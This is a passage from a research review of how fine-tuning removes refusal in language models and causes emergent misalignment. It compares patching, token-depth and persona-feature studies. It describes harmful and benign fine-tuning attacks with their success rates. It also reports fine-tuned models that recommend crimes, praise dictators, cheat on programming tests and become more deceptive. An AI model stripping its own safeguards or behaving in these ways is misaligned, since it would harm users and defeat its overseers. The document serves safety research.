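Patching the original model's state into the fine-tuned one shows more directly where refusal breaks. In Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, patching at layer 12 left the refusal rate at 5% or less. Patching at layer 15 raised it to between 77% and 91%, and patching at layer 18 or above brought it close to the original model's 92% to 96%.

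Patching at layer 12 creates a hybrid model with original layers 0 to 12 and fine-tuned layers 13 to 31, which complies. Patching at layer 15 also restores the original layers 13 to 15, and the model refuses again. The changed weights in those three layers therefore determine whether the model refuses when all the layers below them are original and all the layers above them are fine-tuned.

This doesn't show that refusal is located in layers 13 to 15, because the changes in layers 0 to 12 might also be enough to remove it. Patching in this direction can't test that, since it always erases those changes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their patching gives only an upper bound on the damage. They also found that refusal still disappeared when they froze the lower layers and trained only the rest.

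The transition depth is the shallowest measured layer where patching restores at least half of the recoverable refusal. The next table gives it as a percentage of the network's depth, averaged over the runs in which the attack worked, meaning refusal fell to 20% or less. A dash means the attack worked in none of the runs.

| Model | 5 examples | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 44% | 56% | 53% | 53% |
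| Tulu-3-8B | – | – | 41% | 47% | 47% |
| OLMo-2-7B | – | – | 34% | 50% | 50% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 38% (one run) | 44% | 38% | 53% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | – | 38% (two runs) | 68% | 65% | 65% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 68% | 81% | 75% | 81% | 81% |

With 100 examples, the transition was near the middle in four models, about two-thirds of the way up in Qwen2.5-14B, and four-fifths of the way up in Yi-1.5-9B. Qwen and Yi have 48 layers, while the other four have 32 or 40, so either depth or model family could explain the difference.

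Using one-half as the cut-off makes little difference. In a second set of three Llama runs, the transition was at layer 15 in every run, whether the cut-off was a quarter, a half or three quarters of the ceiling. Retraining moves the transition a bit more. The first set of Llama runs averaged layer 17, and OLMo-2-13B averaged layer 21 in one set and 19 in the other.

### How the depth changes with more harmful examples

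In all six models, the transition was deeper with 100 examples than with the smallest number that worked, but this is modest evidence for a general trend. The models come from four families, and if shifts in either direction were equally likely, all four families would move deeper by chance one time in sixteen. Some of the shifts are also close to the resolution of the measurement. Tulu's shift from 41% to 47%, for example, corresponds to two of its three runs moving one measured layer deeper. In several models, the transition also moved back slightly at some point as the number of examples increased.

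If the trend is real, more training enables the altered upper layers to remove refusal even when they receive an original state from the layers below. The clearest example is Llama, where restoring the state at layer 12 was enough to recover refusal after training on five harmful examples but not after 100. Layer 12 is also the upper edge of the band that Li and colleagues identified as the safety layers in the closely related Llama-3-8B, so an intact state at the top of that band may not preserve refusal after a larger attack.

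Between 50 and 100 examples, the average transition depth stayed the same in all six models. In four of them, Lee and colleagues also measured the depth below which three quarters of the squared weight change lies, and that depth kept increasing over the same range. The weight changes can therefore shift deeper without moving the point where refusal can be restored.

### What the restored state contains

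Lee and colleagues also patched in original states from other prompts. The table shows how often Llama then refused.

| Source of the original state | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 23 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same request | 15–75% | 90–95% | 95–97% | 93–95% |
| A different harmful request | 15–47% | 47–55% | 47–57% | 90–95% |
| A harmless request | 5–10% | 0–7% | 0–3% | 0% |

At layer 27, the state from any harmful request worked about as well as the state from the matching request. At layers 18 and 23, such a state worked only about half the time. The original model seems to have a general refusal signal by the upper layers, while in the lower layers the signal is still partly tied to the particular request.

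In some models, this signal spans more than one direction. Lee and colleagues took the difference between the original and fine-tuned states over many prompts and restored only its main axis. In OLMo-2-13B at layer 22, refusal returned to 100%, the same as when they restored the full state. In Llama, also at layer 22, restoring the full state gave 93% refusal, but restoring only the main axis gave 0%. Restoring everything except the main axis gave only 10%, so restoring refusal in Llama required both parts.

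The original model also doesn't finish producing its refusal direction at the transition depth. The last layers to write that direction into the residual stream were above the transition in two of the four models tested and below it in the other two. Removing the direction at the final layer alone eliminated refusal, so refusal depends on it right up to the output.

### Refusal after 100 harmless examples

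Guo and colleagues started with three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which were the released model and two versions with extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They then trained all the weights of each version on 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca or Dolly, both public collections. The table shows attack success rates on the 330 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

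| Starting model | Before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 100 Dolly examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
| Llama + 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama + 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen + 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen + 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

In all four comparisons, the versions trained on 256 extra safety examples were safer than the released models before the benign training and less safe afterwards. A low attack success rate before fine-tuning is therefore a poor predictor of how well refusal will survive it. Safety training with DPO didn't help much either. The attack success rate of a Llama model aligned that way rose from 0% to 67% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

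One explanation for this kind of collapse is that a few unusual examples push the weights in directions that conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, according to two published ranking methods. Attack success in the three Llama versions was still 53% to 55% with the first method and 62% to 71% with the second, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Conflicting examples probably make the damage worse, but it also happens without them.

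Guo and colleagues describe refusal as far more fragile than general ability. This is fair for Qwen, whose score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 74% to 70% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's score fell from 69% to 55%. Since guessing gives 25%, Llama lost about a third of its margin over chance. The training was evidently harsh enough to damage Llama's general ability as well as its refusal.

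### The evidence for a break in the final layer

Guo and colleagues give three pieces of evidence that refusal breaks at the output end of the model. The first is an increase in sharpness, which is how sensitive refusal is to small changes in a layer's weights. After training on 100 harmless examples, sharpness in the final layer's MLP down projection rose by a factor of 11.2. As a control, they trained a model on SciQ, a set of science questions, and measured how sensitive its correct answers were to such changes. The same kind of harmless fine-tuning raised that sensitivity in the final layer by a factor of only 1.2.

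The gap between 11.2 and 1.2 is partly due to how much each ability declined, since sharpness rises when the target response becomes less likely. Attack success rose from 0% to around 60%, while accuracy on SciQ fell only from 91% to 77%. The same effect could explain why the earlier safety training lowered sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. That training made refusals very likely, and Guo and colleagues measured sharpness on prompts from its training set.

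The pattern across layers is stronger evidence. Sharpness kept falling in the middle layers and rose only near the top, which a general drop in refusal probability wouldn't produce. This makes a change in the last few layers plausible, but it doesn't show that the change removed refusal, especially since fine-tuning usually alters activations most near the top, whatever the task.

Guo and colleagues also found that sharpness was concentrated in fewer directions for safety than for science. In the baseline model, the leading direction accounted for 49% of the measured total for safety and 27% for SciQ. They take this as a sign that refusal depends on a narrow pathway. But refusals all use similar wording, while answers to science questions differ, so the gradients for refusals would tend to point in similar directions even without a narrow pathway.

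They applied the logit lens to the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples and compared the scores of typical refusal and compliance tokens at each layer. Before the benign training, the refusal score grew through the upper layers and ended above the compliance score. Afterwards it still grew, but the compliance score began rising at an earlier layer and reached a higher level. The tendency to refuse was therefore still present but outweighed. The earlier rise in compliance also suggests that something had changed below the final layer.

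The patching result, which seems the most decisive, doesn't show where the damage was. Copying the original model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, but it would have done so wherever in the stack the damage was. The missing 3.1% measures the effect of the fine-tuned normalisation and unembedding matrix. Copying the fine-tuned state into the original model at the final layer put compliance tokens ahead of refusal tokens, which is uninformative for the same reason.

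Guo and colleagues describe a patching effect that increases with depth and becomes dominant at the final layer. An increase below the final layer means that the state entering that layer already differed between the two models in a way that affected refusal. If fine-tuning had changed only the final layer, the two models would have identical states everywhere below it, and patching there would have no effect.

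A large step at the final layer could still result from damage in lower layers, because this kind of patch leaves the earlier prompt positions damaged. If fine-tuning had changed only layer 10, attention in layers 21 to 32 could partly undo a patch at layer 20 by bringing in information from those positions, but no attention comes after a patch at the final layer.

### Do the two studies conflict?

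The two patching experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Lee and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 5 to 100 harmful requests with compliant answers | 100 harmless instructions |
| Weights trained | LoRA on the attention projections | All weights |
| Models patched | Six chat models | Llama-3.1-8B with 10,000 extra safety examples |
| Positions patched | The whole prompt and each new token | The position where the response begins |
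| Outcome | Whether the written response refuses | Lead of refusal tokens over compliance tokens |
| Layer reported | Shallowest that restores half of the recoverable refusal | The one that restores most of the margin |

The difference in the last row explains most of the apparent conflict. Lee and colleagues' patches also worked near the top of the network, where patching at layer 30 in Llama restored refusal to between 92% and 96%. If they had reported the layer with the largest effect, they would also have named one near the top. Guo and colleagues might have named a layer well below the last if they had reported the shallowest one that restored half the margin.

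The choice of patched positions widens the gap between the results. Guo and colleagues patch a single position, so damage from lower layers can return after the patch, which Lee and colleagues' full patch prevents. Guo and colleagues' method should therefore place the recovery at a higher layer, even when both methods are applied to the same fine-tuned model.

Harmful and harmless data may still break refusal at different depths. Harmful examples train a model to comply with the requests it used to refuse. Harmless instructions never mention such requests, and they may make the model more likely to begin any response with an answer, a general change that could well act closer to the output. The two studies also trained different weights. Lee and colleagues' default attack trained only the attention projections, so it couldn't alter the final MLP. Neither study used the other's patch, so the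 effect of the data on depth isn't known. Patching every position of Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama would do much to settle the question.

### Safety training and the first few output tokens

In this literature, "shallow" can also refer to a token's position in the response rather than to a layer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

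To measure this, they took harmful requests $x$ with fixed harmful answers $y$ and compared the next-token probabilities of an aligned model and its base model at each position $k$ in the answer:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The KL divergence between the aligned model and the base model is zero when both give every token the same probability. It was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones in both Llama and Gemma. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully in 42% of cases.

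The first words of a response can also prevent harmful answers. The Llama-2-7B base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining alone teaches a model that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

This result weakens one of Guo and colleagues' arguments. They found that beginning the response with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered attack success in their benignly fine-tuned Llama models, from 59.6% to 2.1% in one and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. They concluded that fine-tuning had left the models' safety-relevant representations intact. But such an opening has the same effect on a base model, so attack success could fall even if nothing from safety training had survived.

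Guo and colleagues also retrained the damaged models on a few safety examples. Ten were enough to bring attack success back to 0% in a model damaged by 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough in a model damaged by 5,000. This is somewhat better evidence that some of the original safety training survived, but we would also need to know how many examples a base model takes to reach 0%. The researchers tested the repaired models on knowledge and reading, which wouldn't show whether the models had started refusing harmless requests.

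Qi and colleagues suggest why safety training acts on the opening of a response. People who write example responses almost never write one that begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses, so once these reliably begin with a refusal, it is rarely penalised for how it would continue a harmful opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a theoretical argument that covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A base model can already continue a long enough opening consistently, so training produces only small gradients at late positions. The first update leaves the model's predictions there nearly unchanged, so the next update is also small at those positions.

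Later fine-tuning attacks also act mostly on the start of the response. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found the largest losses and gradients at the first few tokens. Attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six. The model's predictions had also moved furthest from those of the original model at these early positions.

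They then tested whether protecting the opening would preserve refusal. Their training objective multiplies the gradient for each token $t$ by a weight that depends on how much more likely the token has become since fine-tuning began. With $r_t$ as the ratio of its new probability to its original one, the weight simplifies to

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

The weight on each token's gradient is 1 at the start of fine-tuning and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. For tokens 2 to 5, $\beta_t$ is 2, so a token that has become ten times as likely keeps 2% of its gradient. From the sixth token on, $\beta_t$ is 0.1, and a token with the same increase keeps 89%. After training on 100 harmful examples, attack success was 4.6% with this objective and 88.9% without it. This is good evidence that, in Llama-2, the attack worked mainly by changing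 how responses begin.

### Safety tokens in newer models

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested the protection on more recent models and found it weaker. The attack was also larger than Qi and colleagues', using LoRA to fine-tune on 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful. The table gives attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The last column shows results for the paper's own method, which protects certain words instead of certain positions.

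| Model and ordinary task | No protection | First five tokens protected | Safety tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% |

In Qwen, protecting the first five tokens also prevented the model from improving at mathematics. Its accuracy was 56%, no better than before fine-tuning, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 82%.

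Wang and colleagues' "safety tokens" are vocabulary entries. To find them, they had the aligned model respond to harmful requests, computed how much more probability it gave each token than the base model did, and averaged the difference over all positions in the response. They kept the 50 tokens with the largest average difference. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also "or" and the comma.

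Wang and colleagues tested these safety tokens by changing their scores while a Qwen model generated responses. Raising the scores of all 50 cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while blocking the tokens raised it only to 41.5%. Doing the same to random tokens had almost no effect. The safety tokens are therefore very effective at producing refusals, but blocking them removed little of the model's resistance to attacks. Wang and colleagues conclude that aligned models depend strongly on these tokens, but an increase of eight percentage points is weak evidence for that. The test also seems to have used the base version of Qwen, since they report an attack success rate of only 3% for the aligned version on the same benchmark.

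During harmful fine-tuning, the model became less safe as its confidence in the safety tokens fell. Under ordinary training, the scores of these tokens dropped quickly at the first four positions of the response. This result agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding about early positions and also shows which words are affected.

Wang and colleagues' training penalty keeps the relative probabilities of the safety tokens close to those of the original model, but choosing the right tokens accounts for only a small part of its success. In the news task, attack success on HarmBench was 73.0% with a penalty on the whole vocabulary and 69.0% with the penalty limited to the 50 safety tokens. Giving more weight to the most important of these tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing the reference predictions that the penalty compares the fine-tuned model with. The original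 model is less likely to refuse when given a harmful request followed by the start of a harmful answer, so Wang and colleagues blended in its predictions from the answer without the request.

### Depth in tokens and depth in layers

A model runs through all its layers to produce each token, so a behaviour can depend on the first few tokens without depending on the last few layers. For example, changing a weight in layer 3 might affect only whether the response begins with "I cannot", while changing one in the final layer could affect every word of a long answer.

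Guo and colleagues sometimes conflate position in the response with layer depth. They cite the effect of a refusal opening as evidence that refusal breaks in the "output-side" layers. But that experiment changes the input tokens, which every layer processes. It shows that the start of the response matters, but not which layer failed to produce a refusal opening. Their patching measures only the choice of the first token, so it can't show how many later tokens fine-tuning affected.

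Token depth also depends on the design of the safety training. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. After this training, supplying five harmful tokens succeeded in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before responding to it. The difference between its aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked around the token that states the decision and then faded. Neither result shows whether the layers involved had changed.

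Lee and colleagues' patching could measure how refusal depends on both layer and token position. They restored the original state for every new token. If refusal depends mainly on the opening, restoring only the first five or so tokens should work nearly as well, because even a base model tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. Varying both the patched layer and the number of patched tokens would show whether the transition in the middle layers involves the decision to begin a refusal or something the model needs throughout the response.

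## Which layers carry the broad misbehaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task can make it misbehave far outside that task, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 examples of code with security vulnerabilities, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects. How often this happens depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the strongest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Training on secure code didn't cause emergent misalignment, and neither did training on insecure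 code presented as teaching material.

Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause broad misbehaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

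### How it differs from lost refusal

A model that has lost refusal gives harmful answers to harmful requests, while an emergently misaligned model offers harmful advice or malicious opinions in reply to ordinary questions.

A model can comply with harmful requests without being broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, with no safety training. Its answers to their test prompts were misaligned 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas. About half of the misaligned answers recommended suicide to someone asking about an everyday problem, so training a model to comply can itself have harmful side effects. The model didn't show general malice until the team fine-tuned it on incorrect advice. It then became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version did after the same fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can cause emergent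 misalignment even when there is no safety training to undo.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case in *An Emergent Mirage* by making Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct emergently misaligned and then giving it StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. They found no strong sign of misalignment in its responses and concluded that this kind of training leaves responses to harmful questions largely unaffected. The layers where refusal breaks are therefore a poor guide to where emergent misalignment arises.

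### Features that control misalignment in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning, then tested which of them affected behaviour. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using part of the model's pretraining text. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, averaged each feature's change in activity over nine misaligned models, and kept the 1,000 features with the largest average increases.

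Next they steered with each of these features by adding a multiple of its direction to the state at every token. They limited the multiple so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent, then selected the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding their directions made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The most effective feature, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the others are active on sarcasm and satire.

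Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Malicious characters often give bad advice, so strengthening them is an easy way to fit a dataset of bad advice, but it also strengthens the rest of their behaviour. The steering results support this, because strengthening one existing direction produced broad misalignment without any fine-tuning. However, the autoencoder would have missed any feature that fine-tuning created.

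The toxic persona feature doesn't explain all of the misbehaviour either. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Models trained on different datasets also activated different mixtures of the ten features.

A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), refines the comparison so that features which shift only because of the training topic cancel out. It then selects from the remaining features by hand, favouring labels such as toxic content, uncensored personas and sarcasm. Because of this selection, its list is weak independent evidence that the change was in personas.

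### Whether the features predict behaviour

In Wang and colleagues' study, the toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. This test was only partly independent, because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to find the feature.

They also trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero, so they propose using it as an early warning. Each mixture produced a separate model, though, so the experiment shows that the feature responds to smaller amounts of bad data than the behavioural test does, not that a model in which it is more active will misbehave later. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests provides better support.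 It scored 0% on the main misalignment test even though the feature was more active, and it had become more deceptive on other tests.

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) derives directions from prompts instead of from fine-tuned models. The method compares a model's activations under an evil system prompt with those under a kind one, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026). Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning caused broad persona shifts that could account for emergent misalignment.

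Nadaf used a related contrast in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a cautious speaker. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Repeating this for many responses gave a few main directions in each of four subject areas, and the directions from different areas overlapped far more than random ones would.

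Nadaf then removed these directions from the residual stream at layers 18, 24 and 30 of 48 throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention may have worked partly by blocking that learning.

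The same study casts some doubt on Betley and colleagues' comparison of insecure and educational code. In Nadaf's runs, models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of samples, and models fine-tuned on the same code presented as educational did so in 4.5% to 8.0%. The educational version evidently didn't prevent misalignment at this model size.

### Attention heads that recur across fine-tuned models

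Each layer's attention consists of several heads, which separately read from earlier tokens and add their results to the residual stream. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested whether models misaligned by different data depend on the same heads. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports.

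To get a direction to trace, Haseeb and Tahir first took 50 prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned response, and computed the difference between the average states for the two kinds of response at every layer. They then measured how much fine-tuning had turned the state at the end of a prompt toward that layer's direction. In the medical model, the change in cosine similarity was 0.056 at layer 20, 0.076 at layer 23 and 0.033 at layer 27. Layer 23 of 36 had the largest change in the medical and financial models. In the sports model, layer 23 (0.0731) was practically tied with layer 35 (0.0732). They chose layer 23 for all three models and checked that steering there increased misaligned answers.

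Next they copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the state at layer 23 moved along the misalignment direction. They ranked all 368 heads in the layers below 23 by this movement. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five for all three fine-tuned models. If the rankings were random and independent, the expected number of heads in all three top fives would be less than 0.001.

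The rankings weren't fully independent, though. All three models started from the same weights and trained on advice in a similar format, and all three rankings used the same response pairs, which came from the medical model. Measuring at layer 23 also excluded heads in that layer and above. All the top-ranked heads were in layers 17 to 22, just below the point of measurement, so measuring at a different layer might have produced a different list.

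To test whether the heads affected behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs while it generated answers. For comparison, they did the same with random heads, taking the same number from each layer. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
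|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The replacement didn't make answers less coherent. Each percentage comes from 144 answers to only nine prompts, but the top five heads outperformed all ten random sets in every model. The random heads came from the same layers, so the effect seems to depend on particular heads, and most of the others in those layers seem to matter much less.

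Heads in the same place could still do different things. Haseeb and Tahir therefore transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another. They measured $S$, the average log-probability per token of a misaligned response minus that of an aligned one, and calculated how much of the heads' own effect the transplant recovered:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{transplant}} - S_{\text{original heads}}}{S_{\text{own heads}} - S_{\text{original heads}}}$$

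A value of 1 means the transplanted outputs had the same effect as the model's own, and 0 means they had no more effect than the original model's.

| Source of the head outputs | Into medical | Into financial | Into sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Financial | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Sports | 1.19 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The averages suggest that the heads do similar work in all three models. Results for single prompts ranged from 0.02 to 2.73, partly because the effect in the denominator was often small. The test also used fixed responses, so it doesn't show that a transplant would restore misaligned behaviour when the model writes freely. Haseeb and Tahir also didn't try transplanting outputs from a harmlessly fine-tuned model. If those worked too, the shared function would have little to do with misalignment.

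Even when replacing an attention head's output affects the misbehaviour, this doesn't show which weights caused it, because the output reflects both changes to the head's own weights and changes in the input it receives from earlier layers.

### Shifts on training prompts and on unrelated prompts

If narrow training affects unrelated questions, it should move the activations for both in similar ways. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested this in two 64-layer Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. For every prompt they subtracted the activation before narrow fine-tuning from the activation afterwards. They found the main directions of these shifts on the training prompts, then tried to rebuild each test prompt's shift $x$ from them:

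$$\hat{x} = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big[(x - \mu)\cdot v_j\big]\, v_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the average shift on training prompts and the $v_j$ are the $k$ main directions. With 128 directions, the cosine similarity between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ was about 0.7 to 0.9 at the last prompt token, and consistently higher at layer 32 than at layer 64.

This shows that the two kinds of prompt moved within much the same set of directions. But any fine-tuning might produce a similar overlap, and Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison on a model fine-tuned on harmless data, so we can't tell from this result whether the directions concern misalignment.

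A second result depends less on that missing control. Test prompts that shared the training prompts' main directions before fine-tuning tended to shift in more similar ways. At layer 32, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well the shifts could be rebuilt, compared with 26% at layer 64 and under 5% for random directions at either layer.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict, from activations before narrow fine-tuning, how harmful the answers to each test prompt would be afterwards. A linear model using each prompt's activation along 150 random directions at layer 64 explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in harmlessness scores. It predicted the final score rather than the change in score, so some of its success could come from prompts that tended to get harmful answers regardless of the fine-tuning. They tested only layer 64 this way, so it is unclear whether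 the middle layer would have predicted the scores better.

How well each model has fitted its training data also matters when comparing models. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, and runs that fitted the data better were generally more misaligned. On the largest set of harmful questions, a run with lower training loss never scored more than about two points out of 100 better on alignment than a run with higher loss. One dataset can therefore seem more dangerous than another just because a model has learned it more thoroughly.

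### A plainer explanation

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation and that prompts resembling the training data are affected most. They measured how far 822 chat prompts were from the average training prompt in the original model's activations, then fine-tuned the model and had a judge model score its answers for "evilness". The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. It was −0.07 in models without the harmful training, so the result isn't explained by prompts close to the training data always getting worse answers.

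The figure of −0.73 probably makes the method look better than it is. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged them in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between prompts, and they reported the result from the best layer. But they found the same pattern in many of the other layers they tested, so the conclusion doesn't depend on choosing that one layer.

The format of the training data also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote datasets as either requests for advice or coding tasks with the same content, and the coding format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. Wrong medical information is equally wrong in both formats, but a coding task is less similar to the advice questions in the test.

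Models that become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning may not all share one misalignment direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial training had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction at layer 32 lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.28%. All three of Haseeb and Tahir's datasets were in an advice format, so the shared heads they found may be specific to models trained on advice.

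Li and colleagues also reject the persona explanation, but their evidence for this is weaker. They gave ordinary models a system prompt asking for evil behaviour and found an average correlation with distance of −0.08. They interpret this as no trend, but the correlation was −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma. Even a consistent difference between fine-tuned and prompted models wouldn't rule out personas, because fine-tuning could strengthen a malicious character mostly on prompts that resemble the training data, whereas a system prompt strengthens it on all prompts. Researchers could test this directly by measuring the toxic persona feature on each prompt and checking whether its increase shrinks with distance.

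Adding a few random tokens to a question could change the evilness score by more than 50 points, and distance from the training data didn't predict those changes. Li and colleagues got better predictions by fitting a new direction to the evilness scores, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. This suggests that the original activations contain relevant information beyond similarity to the training data.

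### Response length and unstable signatures

Rao and colleagues question how robust this broad misbehaviour is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The safe advice appeared to remove the misbehaviour within 40 examples, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected the model.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again, so the apparent resistance had come largely from this superficial difference. They also claim in their abstract that rapid realignment largely disappeared, but in the caption of their length-matched plot they still report realignment.

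Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on correct answers for just 35 steps. Misalignment fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with correct health advice, but the correctness of the answers may not be the only reason for the drop.

Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden internal change when misalignment appears, which earlier work had reported. They compared the direction in which the LoRA weights moved before and after each training step. The direction turned sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but the turn didn't coincide with a change in behaviour and didn't recur in later phases. This is evidence against treating a sudden turn as a reliable sign of misalignment. However, the measurements cover the path of the weights during training, in one model and mainly on one dataset, and don't test the features or layers in the other studies.

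### Which claims about layers survive

The best-supported claim is that intervening in the middle layers can control emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues and Nadaf both produced it by adding directions to a model that had not undergone harmful fine-tuning. Because the model never saw the harmful training data, neither the response lengths in that data nor a prompt's distance from it can explain the result.

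There is much less evidence that misalignment begins in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues chose the middle layer in advance, and their main text doesn't compare it with others. As with the refusal direction, steering at one layer can work even if fine-tuning altered the weights in much earlier layers. Nadaf's success at three middle layers is also consistent with changes in earlier layers.

Haseeb and Tahir's scan across layers shows where activations had turned furthest toward a direction computed separately for each layer. They say explicitly that it doesn't identify where misalignment first arises. Zhang and colleagues found more overlap at layer 32 than at layer 64, but two layers aren't enough to locate a peak. Li and colleagues could predict misalignment at many layers, which is evidence against the relevant information being confined to a narrow band. However, a signal can be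 readable in many layers and still originate in one.

Patching activations at every depth, as Lee and colleagues did for refusal, would be more informative. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which studies a defence applied at layer 20, comes closest. In its sweep, patching earlier layers reduced misalignment more than patching later ones. Running such a sweep in both directions on models trained on advice and on code would show whether the transition depth is the same for both or varies with the training data, as the misalignment direction does.

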